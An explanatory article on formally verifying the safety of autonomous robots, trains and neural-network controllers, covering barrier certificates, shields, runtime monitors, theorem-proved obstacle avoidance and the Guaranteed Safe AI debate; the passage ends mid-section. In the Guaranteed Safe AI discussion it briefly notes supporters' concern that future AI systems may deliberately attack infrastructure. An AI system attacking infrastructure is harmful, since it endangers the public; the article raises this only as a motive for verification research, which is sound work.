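# Formal safety verification of autonomous systems that meet obstacles and conditions outside their models

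## What a safety proof assumes and how an unknown obstacle breaks it

Formal safety verification uses mathematical proof to show that a machine will never enter a dangerous state. Engineers apply it to autonomous systems, such as mobile robots, driverless cars, drones and spacecraft, which choose their own movements. A proof covers every situation its mathematical model can represent, usually infinitely many, and can do so with no time limit, whereas a test drive covers only the situations that came up during it. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of commercial aviation, where designers must deal with any failure whose probability is above one in a billion. No test programme flies long enough to show that a failure is that rare.

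A safety proof is about a model, which was written before the machine began operating. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) states that the proof carries over to the real machine only as far as the model is adequate. *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (2016) states that any model would deviate from the real robot to some extent. Some mismatch is therefore certain, and the important question is which mismatches could hurt someone.

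### The model and the certificate

The *state* x of a system is the list of numbers that describes it at one moment, such as a robot's position and speed. The *dynamics* f are the rule that gives the next state from the current state and the action taken. The *controller*, or policy, π picks an action for each state. In a learned controller, π is a neural network, usually trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by a numerical reward).

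Put the controller together with the machine and surroundings it acts on and the result is the *closed-loop system*:

x(t+1) = f(x(t), π(x(t)))

Here t counts time steps. With f and π fixed, each starting state leads to exactly one sequence of states. The *unsafe set*, S_u, contains the states the system must never enter, such as those in which the robot touches an obstacle. S_0 is the set of permitted starting states.

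Following every possible future from every possible start is hopeless, since there are infinitely many of both. A *barrier certificate* avoids the need. It is a function B that attaches a number to each state, and Lv, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair*, ask three things of it:

1. B(x) ≤ 0 for every starting state x in S_0.
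2. B(x) > 0 for every unsafe state x in S_u.
3. B(f(x, π(x))) ≤ λ·B(x) for every state x outside S_u, where λ is a constant between 0 and 1.

These conditions are enough to keep the system safe forever. The system starts with B ≤ 0, by condition 1. If B ≤ 0 at some step t, the state is not unsafe, because condition 2 makes B positive on every unsafe state. Condition 3 therefore applies, and the next value of B is at most λ times the current one, so it is also zero or negative. By induction, B ≤ 0 at every step, and the system never reaches an unsafe state.

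Lv and colleagues describe condition 3 as preventing the barrier value from increasing, which is exactly true only when λ is 1. With a smaller λ, a negative value can rise towards zero (from −10 to −5, for example, if λ is one half) but can't cross it.

The argument never follows a trajectory; each condition concerns a single state or a single step. But it uses S_0, S_u, f and π, and if any of these doesn't match the real world, the conclusion no longer follows.

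### A robot, a wall and a box

For example, a robot drives down a straight corridor at 4 m/s toward a wall 20 m ahead. It cannot steer, and its brakes slow it by 2 m/s every second. A body moving at speed v that brakes at rate b travels v²/(2b) before it stops, so this robot needs 16/4 = 4 m to stop. The state is the pair (p, v), where p is the distance covered so far, and the unsafe set is every state with p ≥ 20.

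Let the controller follow one rule, ten times a second. It keeps the present speed if, after one more tenth of a second, full braking would still bring the robot to rest at or before the 19 m mark. Otherwise it brakes fully. A certificate for this system is

B(p, v) = max(0, p + v²/4 − 19)

with λ = 1. The sum p + v²/4 is the spot where the robot would come to rest if it braked now. At the start that spot is 4 m along, so B is 0 and condition 1 holds. At the wall or beyond it B is at least 1, so condition 2 holds. For condition 3, B must never grow. Full braking leaves the stopping spot exactly where it was, and the controller keeps its speed only when the stopping spot will remain within 19 m, where B is 0. The robot will never hit the wall.

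Now somebody leaves a box in the corridor, 6 m in front of the robot. The robot can't get past it, so every state with p ≥ 6 is now unsafe. In the state with p = 6 and v = 4, the stopping spot is 10 m along, well short of 19, so B is 0. Condition 2 requires B to be positive there, so the certificate fails. The controller fails too, because its rule is based only on the wall, so the robot drives on at full speed and hits the box after 1.5 seconds. Full braking from the moment the box appeared would have stopped the robot with 2 m to spare. If an engineer replaces the 19 with a 5 in both the rule and the certificate, all three conditions hold again.

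If the box is only 3 m ahead, the robot can't stop in time, because it needs 4 m. Even with maximum braking, it hits the box after one second at 2 m/s. No braking rule can prevent the collision. A valid certificate would imply that the collision doesn't happen, so none can exist for any controller.

Hobbs and colleagues describe this difference with two sets of states. The *constraint set* contains every state that currently breaks no rule. A car two feet from a wall and moving towards it at 100 miles per hour is in the constraint set because it hasn't hit anything, even though a crash is inevitable. The smaller *safe set* contains only the states from which some controller can keep the system out of the unsafe set forever. (Hobbs and colleagues call this, the largest possible safe set, the viability kernel. Lv and colleagues use "safe set" more loosely, for everything outside S_u.) When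 the box is at 6 m, the robot is still in its safe set but needs a new controller, whereas with the box at 3 m it is already outside the set.

The original proof was correct in both cases. The robot in the model never reaches the 20 m mark, and the robot in the corridor happens not to reach it either. The error was an incomplete unsafe set.

*What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin, 2025) states the general pattern as an implication. If the model has the safety property, and the assumptions linking the model to the world are true, then the real system has the property in its real surroundings. The corridor proof establishes the first condition. The second included the assumption "there is nothing in the corridor but the wall", which the box made false. When an assumption is false, the proof no longer gives a reason to expect safety, but the robot won't necessarily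 crash. It would have missed the box if the box had stood against the side wall, out of its path.

### Four ways the world can depart from the model

The box in the corridor is a new unsafe region. In the notation of Lv and colleagues, the unsafe set grows from S_u to the union of S_u and a new set, while the machine itself behaves as before. They point out that this causes two separate problems. The controller was not trained to avoid the new region and may steer into it, and the certificate may fail condition 2 there. Fixing only one of these problems still leaves the system without a safety proof.

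When the dynamics change, f is wrong. Suppose the floor is wet and the brakes can decelerate the robot at only 1 m/s². The robot now needs 8 m to stop, but its rule still starts braking about 5 m before the wall, so it hits the wall at roughly 2.4 m/s. The list of obstacles is complete here, but condition 3 fails because braking no longer keeps the stopping spot fixed.

Other agents (people, vehicles, animals and other robots) can behave in ways the model excludes. If the box at 6 m is replaced by a cart rolling towards the robot at 1.5 m/s, the robot brakes at once but still collides with the cart after 1.5 seconds, while moving at 1 m/s. This case deserves its own heading because a limit on what a pedestrian will do rests on a guess about behaviour, unlike a braking limit, which is based on physics and measurement. It could also be classed as a fault in f, since a complete model would include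 the cart's motion.

A current example is *Synergistic Simplex* (2026), a design in which machine-learning components and a safety layer exchange information. Its guarantee assumes that all obstacles are static. The paper extends the guarantee to highways where a barrier separates oncoming traffic, because obstacles that move away from the vehicle only add to the distance available for stopping. That extension seems a little too broad, since a car that cuts in from the next lane reduces that distance. The paper describes crossing and adversarial agents as an open problem.

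Finally, sensor readings can be wrong. The controller then acts on an estimate of the state, but condition 3 was checked for the true state. If the robot's range sensor overstates every distance by 2 m, a robot that plans to stop 1 m short of the wall begins to brake 3 m from it and hits it at 2 m/s. The model may be correct except for its unstated assumption that x is what the sensor reports.

These four problems can occur together. A box that the sensor misses is both a new unsafe region and a sensing failure, and a method that handles new unsafe regions may depend on the sensor detecting them. The repair method of Lv and colleagues, for example, takes the new obstacle as an input, which a perception system has to supply.

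Other papers give slightly different lists. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) lists the system itself, sensor inputs, distortion in the environment and erroneous human behaviour as sources of uncertainty. *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (2026) calls for safety conclusions to stay conditional on the dynamics, the state estimate, the uncertainty bounds and the operating conditions. The lists largely overlap, and the exact boundaries between categories matter little.

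Li and colleagues reviewed 104 papers from 2014 to 2024 on control, verification and runtime assurance (checking a system while it operates), and extracted 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees. Safety was the most common guarantee. When they labelled the assumptions by type, 53.8 per cent of the labels concerned how the model abstracts the system and where it is valid. Another 7.1 per cent concerned the environment and other agents, and 8.5 per cent concerned sensing and perception. Perception assumptions were less common behind safety guarantees than behind performance guarantees.

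Some papers state their assumptions about sensing explicitly. A 2021 paper by Liren Yang and Necmiye Ozay, for example, proves safety only if no more than a set number of measurements go missing in any window of a fixed length. But many analyses seem to take good sensing for granted. The survey's percentages may be off because the papers were labelled manually, the broad "abstraction" label may include assumptions about sensors, and the selection probably under-represents work on perception. The survey also covers only published work, and the engineers of a deployed system may have checked things that no paper mentions.

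### What a disturbance bound covers

Engineers usually account for variation in the brakes with a *disturbance bound*. They add an input w to the model to represent friction, wind, wear and other disturbances, and assume that w always stays within a set W. The proof must then hold for every w in W. *Construction of Parametric Barrier Functions for Dynamical Systems using Interval Analysis* (2015) formulates the barrier condition this way for continuous-time systems: wherever B is zero, the dynamics must push the state back to the permitted side for every w in W.

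Suppose the engineer assumes that the robot's braking may be anywhere from 1.6 to 2 m/s². The worst case needs 16/3.2 = 5 m, so the robot starts to brake at the 14 m mark and stops between 18 m and 19 m. Nobody knows in advance what the floor will be like, but the proof still holds because this uncertainty is *modelled*, meaning that it lies inside the assumed bounds.

On the wet floor, where braking is 1 m/s², the robot would not stop until the 22 m mark, so it hits the wall at 2 m/s. This uncertainty is *unmodelled*, meaning that it affects safety and lies outside both the model and the proof's error bounds. Braking at 1.5 m/s² would also be outside the bound, and the proof as stated doesn't cover it, but the robot would stop at about 19.3 m and miss the wall because of the spare metre in front of it.

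Safety can degrade gradually as a disturbance grows. *Input-to-State Safety With Control Barrier Functions* (2018) shows that a small disturbance can push a system out of the set its controller protects, but only into a slightly larger set, whose size depends on the size of the disturbance. In the related framework of *Barrier States Theory for Safety-Critical Multi-Objective Control* (2023), however, a disturbance large enough to violate the safety condition can void the guarantee, and even a small one can do so if the system starts close to the edge of the safe set.

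A disturbance bound doesn't help with the box, because it limits how far the robot's motion may stray from the prediction. The box changes which states are unsafe without affecting how the robot moves, so the robot can follow its predicted path exactly and still crash.

Making every bound enormous would restrict the robot too much. If the engineer allows for braking as weak as 1 m/s², a robot driving at 4 m/s must always keep 8 m clear, so it can never drive at that speed in a shorter corridor. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), which tests safety components in a driving simulator, reports that planning for the worst case makes the guarantee strong but can also make the vehicle so cautious that it loses much of its usefulness and its users' trust.

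An incomplete model is a deeper problem than an inaccurate one. *System Theoretic View on Uncertainties* (Gansch and Adee, 2023) explains the difference with an astronomer who believes a universe contains two planets and models them as points. Real planets are lumpy, so the predictions are slightly wrong. This inaccuracy is a known unknown, because the astronomer is aware of it and can improve the model or bound the error. Then the planets move in a way that falls outside the error bound, because there is a third planet. The third planet is an unknown unknown that makes the model incomplete, and more precise measurements of the first two planets would not have fixed that.

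The wet floor could be of either kind. The engineer may have known that friction varies but chosen too narrow a range, or nobody may have thought about water. Gansch and Adee acknowledge that the boundary is blurred and suggest surprise as a rough test. They also say that unknown unknowns never go away completely for vehicles in open surroundings. *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (2024) similarly concludes that designers cannot model aspects of the environment they don't know about and have to rely on expectations of what might happen.

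### Shields, monitors and backup controllers

Since no one can list everything beforehand, many designs add protection that acts while the system runs. Three components recur.

A *shield* is a verified component that checks each action of an unverified controller and replaces the unsafe ones. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) brought the idea to learned controllers and also describes a variant that gives the controller a list of safe actions before it chooses. In the paper's example of a car heading for a cliff, the shield has to slow the car long before the edge. To predict the danger that early, it needs a simplified model of the surroundings that errs on the side of caution. The shield will not slow the car in advance for a cliff that is missing from the model. *Towards Responsible AI* calls this reliance on a predefined model a fundamental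 limitation.

A *runtime monitor* is software that checks during operation whether an assumption or safety condition still holds. *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes one kind that checks whether the model allows the change from an earlier state to the present one. Under full braking, the corridor robot's speed should fall by 0.2 m/s every tenth of a second. On the wet floor it falls by only 0.1 m/s, so the monitor raises an alarm. The alarm is correct but comes too late, because the robot is by then about 5 m from the wall and needs 8 m to stop.

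A *backup controller* is a simple verified controller that takes over when a monitor raises an alarm. A ground robot's backup may simply brake to a halt. A fixed-wing aircraft can't stop in mid-air, so its backup may fly a holding circle instead, as Hobbs and colleagues note. Braking prevents a collision with the box at 6 m if something detects the box in time, but it doesn't prevent one with the box at 3 m.

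### Verifying again and approving again

"Re-certifying" a system after a change can mean two different things. *Re-verification* repeats the mathematical safety check. For the box at 6 m, that means finding a controller and a function B that satisfy the three conditions for the enlarged unsafe set, either from scratch or by repairing the old certificate only around the box. *Re-certification* is renewed approval by an authority or assessor, under whatever rules apply to that class of machine. Hobbs and colleagues draw the same distinction between verification, which determines whether a system meets its requirements, and certification, which determines whether it conforms to a set of criteria or standards. Lv and colleagues use "re-certification" for the mathematical task, which is a natural name for work on a barrier *certificate*, although the task doesn't involve approval by an authority.

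Either the proof or the approval can become outdated while the other remains valid. A computer might produce a valid new certificate within a minute while the approval still describes the old system. Or an assessor might approve a vehicle for a whole class of surroundings. One more box in a corridor would then require no new approval, even though the proof for that corridor no longer holds.

Control engineers have long treated safety as staying inside a known safe set. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a workshop held for the US National Science Foundation, calls for methods that also respond to events nobody specified in advance. The evidence now offered for this kind of safety includes theorems, exhaustive computation, trials with real sensors, failure statistics and accident records. Each kind of evidence has to be judged by which of the four departures it covers and on what assumption.

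## Logical proofs that leave the obstacle or the dynamics open

When the box appeared in the corridor, the engineer had to change a 19 to a 5 and check the three certificate conditions again. The argument didn't depend on the wall being at exactly 20 m, so the engineer could have avoided most of that work by using a variable for the number, proving the conditions once for all its values, and filling in the value when the box appeared. Theorem provers, which are programs that check a mathematical proof step by step, make such proofs practical for real machines.

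### A train that has to stop in time

In a train or robot, the software makes decisions at separate moments, and the position and speed change continuously between them. Engineers call such a machine a *hybrid system*. André Platzer's *differential dynamic logic* describes the machine in one program, with ordinary commands for the software and differential equations for the motion. The program can also leave a choice open, such as "set the acceleration to any value between these two", and a proof must hold for every way of making the choice.

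Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, explain the method with a train that must stop before a point e, where the track that the scheduler has cleared for it ends. The claim to prove is

Init → [(Ctrl; Plant)*] Safe

The star means "repeat any number of times" and the square brackets mean "after every possible run". So if Init is true at the start, Safe stays true however often the controller decides and the train then moves. The parts are:

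- Init: x + v²/(2b) ≤ e, where x is the train's position, v its speed and b its braking rate.
- Ctrl: brake at rate b, or accelerate at rate A. The train may accelerate only if x + vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/(2b) ≤ e, where T is the longest time between two decisions.
- Plant: position changes at rate v and speed at the chosen acceleration, for at most T seconds, and the speed never drops below zero.
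- Safe: x ≤ e.

The long inequality is the *guard* on acceleration. Suppose the train runs at 20 m/s, brakes at 1 m/s², accelerates at 0.5 m/s², and its controller runs once a second. If the train brakes now, it needs 200 m to stop. If it accelerates for one more second, it covers 20.25 m, reaches 20.5 m/s and then needs another 210.1 m to stop. The train may accelerate only if at least about 230.4 m of track ahead is clear, and otherwise it must brake.

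The proof needs a *loop invariant*, a condition that is true at the start, stays true through every round of the loop and implies safety. Init itself does the job. It places the train's stopping point, x + v²/(2b), at or before e, and the train can't be past e if its stopping point isn't. Braking leaves the stopping point where it is, exactly as in the corridor. Acceleration pushes it forward, and furthest after the full T seconds, which is the case the guard tests. (The stopping point minus e is zero or negative wherever the invariant holds, so it works like the barrier certificate of the previous section.)

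A theorem prover such as KeYmaera X, which Platzer's group uses, splits the claim into simpler ones. To prove a claim about "brake or accelerate", it treats braking and acceleration separately, and it continues until only inequalities between real numbers remain. An algorithm can decide whether these hold, although the computation required grows steeply with the number of variables. No algorithm can complete the whole proof for arbitrary programs and equations (Fulton and Platzer, 2018, *Safe AI for CPS*), so a person often has to supply the invariant.

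The proof holds for all values of its variables that satisfy Init. For the box 6 m ahead of the corridor robot, e is set to 5 to keep the spare metre, and the theorem applies from that moment with no new proof. For the box at 3 m, Init is false because the robot needs 4 m to stop. The formula is still true because it is conditional on Init, but it no longer guarantees anything about this robot.

Fulton and Platzer's own example is a car on a straight road with an obstacle at position o, which the proof leaves unspecified. The same proof also allows for a disturbance of up to d in the car's acceleration. The car can therefore count on braking of only b − d, and must keep a gap of more than v²/(2(b − d)). With b = 2 and d = 0.4, the corridor robot needs 5 m, the same worst case as before.

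### Ground robots among moving obstacles

Using a symbol for an obstacle's position doesn't help much if the obstacle moves. *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* extends the method to a robot that drives along arcs on a flat floor among obstacles that may turn or change speed at any instant, limited only by a top speed V. Since "safe" is hard to define when others can drive into a robot that has done nothing wrong, the paper proves four grades of safety.

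*Static safety* means that the robot never touches an obstacle that stands still. *Passive safety* means that no collision happens while the robot is moving, so anything that hits it hits a parked robot. For this the robot may accelerate or choose a new curve only if its distance to the obstacle is more than

s²/(2b) + V·s/b + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + ε(s + V))

where s is the robot's speed, A its greatest acceleration and ε its longest reaction time. The leading term is the robot's braking distance. V·s/b is how far the obstacle can come while the robot brakes, and the rest covers the reaction time, in which the robot may still be speeding up. Setting V to zero gives the condition for static safety.

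Passive safety still allows the robot to stop right in front of a vehicle that can no longer avoid it. Under *passive friendly safety*, the robot must also leave the obstacle enough room to stop. This adds V²/(2b_o) + τV to the required distance, where b_o is the obstacle's weakest braking and τ is its longest reaction time. *Passive orientation safety* is for robots that can't see in every direction. The robot is responsible only for obstacles in its field of view, and it must always be able to stop before it leaves the area it could see when it chose its curve.

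The corridor robot has speed s = 4 m/s, braking b = 2 m/s², a reaction time of 0.1 s and no acceleration, and the cart rolls towards it at 1.5 m/s. The robot travels 4 m while braking, the cart covers 3 m in those two seconds, and the gap closes by another 0.55 m during the reaction time, for a total of 7.55 m. In the previous section, the robot began to brake when the cart was 6 m away, and it crashed. If it had begun when the cart was at least 7.55 m away, it would have stopped before the cart reached it. The cart might then have rolled into the stationary robot, which passive safety permits.

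| Grade | Assumption about obstacles | Gap the corridor robot needs |
|---|---|---|
| Static | They never move | 4.4 m |
| Passive | Top speed V | 7.55 m |
| Passive friendly | Top speed V, weakest braking (here 1 m/s²), longest reaction time (here 0.5 s) | 9.4 m |
| Passive orientation | Top speed V, and those out of view keep clear | 7.55 m to anything visible, and 4.4 m of visible path |

These figures assume perfect sensors and brakes, but the paper also proves passive safety with bounded errors. An error of up to 2 m in the robot's measured position adds 2 m to the gap. If the measured speed may be wrong, the robot assumes the highest speed it might have. If the floor can cut the robot's braking by half, the gap grows to 14.55 m. To allow for an error in an obstacle's position, the robot enlarges the obstacle on its map. The proofs need a hard limit on each error, so if an engineer takes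 a limit from a statistical confidence interval, safety holds only with some probability.

None of this covers an obstacle that the sensors miss, or a box that falls off a shelf 3 m in front of the robot. The model lets the nearest obstacle be anywhere, but when an obstacle is too close to pass the distance test, the robot brakes along the path it checked one decision earlier. That path is guaranteed safe only from obstacles that already existed at the time of the check and have moved no faster than V since.

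The proofs take fairly little human effort and computing time. For passive safety, a person wrote 12 lines of hints, and KeYmaera X filled in 51,956 steps in 268 seconds. The slowest safety proof, for passive orientation, took about 17 minutes. Another proof covers any number of obstacles, each with its own top speed.

A robot that never moves satisfies all of these theorems, so the paper also proves that its robots can make progress in two cases. The robot can reach a waypoint on an empty lane, and it can get through an intersection if the crossing vehicle never drops below some minimum speed. Without that condition, the crossing vehicle could block the intersection permanently, and no controller could get the robot through.

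### Monitors that compare the motion with the model

The 7.55 m gap relies on the assumption that carts roll at 1.5 m/s or less. ModelPlex, a method by Stefan Mitsch and Platzer, turns such assumptions into checks that a robot can run while it drives. It derives a plain arithmetic formula from the verified model, with a proof that the formula is correct. The robot's computer evaluates the formula at every decision.

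ModelPlex produces two kinds of formula. A *controller monitor* tests whether the verified controller allows the software's chosen action. When a robot is about to accelerate, this mostly means testing the distance condition. A controller monitor wrapped around a learned controller is a shield. A *model monitor*, like the one in the wet-floor example, tests whether the model allows the change since the last measurement. When Fulton and Platzer's car is braking, its speed after t seconds must be v − bt, give or take the permitted disturbance, and the obstacle must not have moved.

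With b = 2 and a disturbance of up to 0.4, the corridor robot's speed should fall by 0.16 to 0.2 m/s in each tenth of a second of full braking. A fall of only 0.15 m/s raises the alarm. The robot slowed at that rate on the floor where it stopped at 19.3 m and hit nothing, so an alarm doesn't mean a crash is coming. The box would also raise an alarm if o holds the nearest obstacle the sensors report, because o would jump from 20 to 6. If the sensors miss the box, o stays at 20 and every check passes.

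A backup controller usually takes over after an alarm. In *Safe AI for CPS*, Fulton and Platzer describe an alternative for learned controllers called *justified speculative control*. As long as the model monitor's check passes, the learner may choose only actions that the proof covers. Once the check fails, the learner may choose any action, and it receives extra reward for returning to behaviour that fits the model. In experiments this brought the system back quickly, but it carries no guarantee.

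### Several candidate models at once

*Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* tries to keep a guarantee when nobody knows which model is right. Before operation, engineers prepare a finite set of candidate models, each with its own safety proof, controller monitor and model monitor. The machine then repeats four steps:

1. It lists the actions that the controller monitors of *all* remaining candidates accept.
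2. The learned controller picks one of them.
3. The machine acts and measures the result.
4. It discards every candidate whose model monitor can't explain that result.

The corridor robot might have two candidate models, a dry floor with braking of 2 m/s² and a wet floor with braking of 1 m/s². At first it has to be safe under both, so it starts braking about 11 m along the corridor, early enough for the wet floor. If its speed then falls by 0.2 m/s in a tenth of a second, the wet model is ruled out, and the robot can speed up again and brake later. If its speed falls by 0.1 m/s in that time, the dry model is ruled out, and the robot is already braking early enough.

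The safety theorem, proved by induction, assumes that one candidate is accurate. The accurate candidate fits every measurement, so the machine never discards it. Every action must therefore pass that candidate's controller monitor, and the candidate's safety proof shows that such actions lead to safe states. The machine doesn't need to identify the accurate candidate. The theorem also requires that in every state, some action passes the monitors of all the remaining candidates. This could fail if one candidate required braking and another required getting out of the way.

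The induction requires an accurate candidate. Suppose the floor is icy and the brakes slow the robot at only 0.5 m/s². The robot again starts to brake about 11 m along, and its speed falls by 0.05 m/s in the first tenth of a second. Neither candidate fits that drop, so the algorithm discards both. But the robot now needs 16 m to stop and has about 9 m, so it hits the wall at roughly 2.6 m/s. The algorithm as published permits an action if every remaining candidate accepts it. Once no candidates remain, it therefore permits every action. For this case, Fulton and Platzer suggest falling back, as a last resort, on an unverified model that seems to fit.

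Much therefore depends on which models the engineers put in the set. *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* offers a small library of *verification-preserving model updates*, each of which changes a model and repairs its proof at the same time. One adds a disturbance to the motion, another makes a stationary obstacle move in a circle, and a third uses recorded data to build a model with linear equations and a controller for it. With such updates, the original set needn't contain the accurate model as long as some sequence of updates leads to it, but someone still has to think of the right kind of change.

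A large set also makes the machine more cautious, because it must satisfy every candidate. The paper therefore includes a version that favours safe actions likely to rule out a candidate. If, for each false candidate, every state has a safe action that distinguishes it from the accurate one, the machine eventually rules out all the false candidates, but this is not guaranteed in general.

The main experiment simulated adaptive cruise control, in which a car follows another and an unknown factor scales its acceleration. Over 1,000 training episodes, the method had no crashes, while justified speculative control had 204. In a second simulation, a car drove through an intersection and then past a pedestrian at a crosswalk. These experiments show that the algorithm works as proved when the initial set of models contains the true one, which the theorem assumes. They don't test how often a set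 chosen for a real system would contain the true model.

### Shields that loosen as knowledge grows

Friction can take any value in a range, so a finite list of floors is a clumsy way to describe it. Feng and colleagues represent the unknown quantity as a symbol in the proof and give the controller bounds on it. In their second train example, a command u produces an actual acceleration of θu + φ, where θ and φ are unknown. The shield has only a lower bound on θ and an upper bound on φ, so the guaranteed braking is b times the lower bound on θ, minus the upper bound on φ.

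Suppose the train is travelling at 20 m/s with b = 1 m/s². If θ is at least 0.8 and φ at most 0.2, the shield can rely on braking of 0.6 m/s² and must allow 333 m for stopping. If measurements later show that θ is at least 0.95 and φ at most 0.05, the reliable braking rises to 0.9 m/s² and the stopping distance drops to 222 m. No new proof is necessary, because the original one covers all values of the bounds.

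The hard part is getting the bounds from noisy measurements. Suppose the train measures the acceleration caused by a slope with a normally distributed error whose standard deviation is 0.1 m/s², and the allowed chance of a wrong bound is one in ten million. With one measurement, the bound has to be 5.2 standard deviations, or 0.52 m/s², above the reading. Averaging 25 independent measurements at the same spot cuts the standard deviation to a fifth, which reduces the margin to about 0.1 m/s².

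On real track, the measurements come from different places, and the slope varies between them. The designer assumes a limit on how fast it varies, so a reading is less useful the farther away it was taken. The train can rely on a few nearby readings or average many distant ones. A learned component makes this choice. A bad choice can't break the guarantee and can only waste the *safety budget*, the total probability of failure that the designer accepts. Each new statistical bound uses part of this budget. When it runs out, the shield keeps the bounds it already has.

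Two restrictions keep the statistics valid. The learned component can see which measurements exist but not their values, since otherwise it could select only the favourable ones. A measurement used for one decision cannot be reused for a later one, because the train's later position may already depend on it. Under these restrictions, and if the model is correct, the system stays safe with a probability of at least one minus the budget.

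Feng and colleagues also require that tighter bounds only enlarge the set of states that the invariant accepts. If new knowledge could shrink the set, a train that was safe a moment ago might end up outside it, with no safe action left. Adding a new obstacle would shrink the set, so the method has to start from the worst case and remove restrictions as knowledge improves, rather than start from a map of known obstacles and add to it.

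In one of the four case studies, a robot with a lamp has to cross a river at night by a bridge whose position it doesn't know. The whole river counts as unsafe until the robot has seen the bridge, and then a strip of it counts as safe. The robot learned to walk to the bank, switch on its lamp and follow the river until it found the bridge. In the other three studies, a train carries goods up and down one hill, a train runs on a different track in each episode, and an aircraft avoids an intruder. The aircraft treats the intruder as hostile until it has evidence that the intruder is following the standard collision-avoidance rules.

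All experiments were simulations, with three training runs for each setting. The table gives averages. "Fixed shield" means a shield that never updates its bounds, and a higher score means better performance at the task.

| Case | Crashes without a shield (training / testing) | Score without a shield | Score with adaptive shield | Score with fixed shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hill | 110.7 / 1.3 | 8.3 | 7.0 | 5.5 |
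| Varied tracks, irregular slopes and accurate sensors | 102.7 / 0 | 10.0 | 9.1 | 5.8 |
| Varied tracks, regular slopes and noisy sensors | 94.3 / 0.7 | 9.5 | 9.1 | 5.8 |
| River | 325.7 / 0.7 | 3.9 | 4.2 | −5.0 |
| Aircraft | 987.0 / 25.0 | 6.7 | 6.6 | 4.5 |

Neither kind of shield allowed any crashes in these settings. The theorem predicts this result for simulators that obey the model, so it is mainly evidence that the software is correct. The adaptive shield recovered most of the performance lost with the fixed one. On the river, the fixed shield prevented the robot from learning the task, while the adaptive shield led to slightly better performance than no shield. The adaptive shield added at most 15 per cent to training time. Of the 32 statements that the designers had to prove, 27 needed little or no human help, and an experienced user could prove each of the others in under an hour.

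The guarantee holds only in what Feng and colleagues call a *compatible environment*, one in which the equations of motion, the starting bounds and the description of the sensor noise are all correct. The unknown quantities may vary with place but not with time. If a track iced over halfway through a run, a bound that was correct earlier could become false, and the shield would keep using it.

### Whether such proofs can reach the physical world

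The train proof combines a model of how things move, a statement of what counts as safe, and a program that checks the reasoning. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) proposes the same three components for AI systems in general and calls them the *world model*, *safety specification* and *verifier*. The guarantee can be a proof or a sound upper bound on the probability of harm, like the safety budget of Feng and colleagues. Goldhaber and Omohundro (2024) write in *Provably Safe AI* that the proposal broadened an idea that Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro put forward in September 2023.

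Dickson (2024) argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that formal verification works by deduction from completely specified rules, and that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set. Zac Hatfield-Dodds argues in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that a proof only shifts the problem to showing that the world model matches the world closely enough. He would rather spend the effort asking directly what could go wrong.

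*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by one of the proposal's co-authors, answers both critiques and treats them as the two most substantive. Supporters also argue that future AI systems may attack infrastructure deliberately, and that no set of tests covers every attack a clever opponent could find, whereas a proof covers every attack its model can express. This is a good reason to want a proof, but it doesn't show that anyone can write an adequate model.

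Dickson's objection seems too strong for some machines, such as the ground robots. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* calls for a world model that covers every effect relevant to the specification and, where possible, errs on the side of caution. The model need not be complete. A proof of passive safety needs a top speed for pedestrians but no theory of how they behave, because "never hit anything while moving" depends on a few quantities that an engineer can measure or bound. If the specification is that an AI system should do no serious harm to people, nobody can yet list the relevant quantities, so his objection has much more force.

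Hatfield-Dodds's point also applies to robots, as the box in the corridor showed. Still, a proof gives the engineer a short, explicit list of things to check: the fastest obstacle, the weakest braking, the longest delay, and the largest sensor error. That list is a good start on the question Hatfield-Dodds wants to ask.

The disagreement is about the model, so better provers won't settle it. For a robot, the weakest part is probably the sensors that supply the values. Fulton and Platzer wrote in 2018 that formally specifying correct perception was still an open problem.

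## Computer verification of neural network controllers

The train in the previous section had a controller with one rule, so a person could find an invariant for it. A neural network controller instead computes each action by arithmetic on hundreds or thousands of numbers, called weights, set during training. Nobody can tell from the weights why an action is safe.

A hand-made proof can sometimes still be used for a neural network controller. *Vancomycert* (2026) describes a method called VerSAILLE, which turns a set of actions proved safe in KeyMaera X into a requirement on the network. If a computer can show that the network always picks an action from this set, the proof applies to the network too. But someone has to find the set of safe actions first. If nobody can, the computer has to find the safety argument as well as check it.

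### Training a certificate and searching for its failures

Nothing in the three certificate conditions says that a person must write the function B. It can be a second neural network, trained for the purpose. Training alone proves nothing, because it uses only a sample of states, so engineers pair a *learner* with a *verifier*:

1. The learner picks sample states and trains B until no sample violates a condition. It often trains the controller at the same time, as in *A General Framework for Verification and Control of Dynamical Models* (2023).
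2. The verifier searches all states, not just the samples, for one that violates a condition.
3. If it finds such a state, called a *counterexample*, the learner adds it to the training data and trains again.
4. If the verifier proves that no counterexample exists, B is a valid certificate and the loop ends.

This loop is usually called *counterexample-guided inductive synthesis* (CEGIS). In step 1, the learner minimises a penalty that is zero wherever the conditions hold. For condition 3, the penalty at a state x could be B(f(x, π(x))) − λ·B(x) if that is positive, and zero otherwise.

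The loop may never end, because correcting B in one place can make it wrong in another. The verifier may also run out of time. Neither failure shows that the controller is unsafe. In *Joint Differential Optimization and Verification for Certified Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Zhan and colleagues (2022) try to make better use of failed attempts. Their method looks for a polynomial certificate, measures how far it is from meeting the conditions, and computes how to adjust the controller to reduce the shortfall.

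### Checking every state with a grid

Step 2 has to check infinitely many states with finitely many calculations. One way is to check the points of a grid and require each point to pass by a margin large enough to ensure that the states around it pass too.

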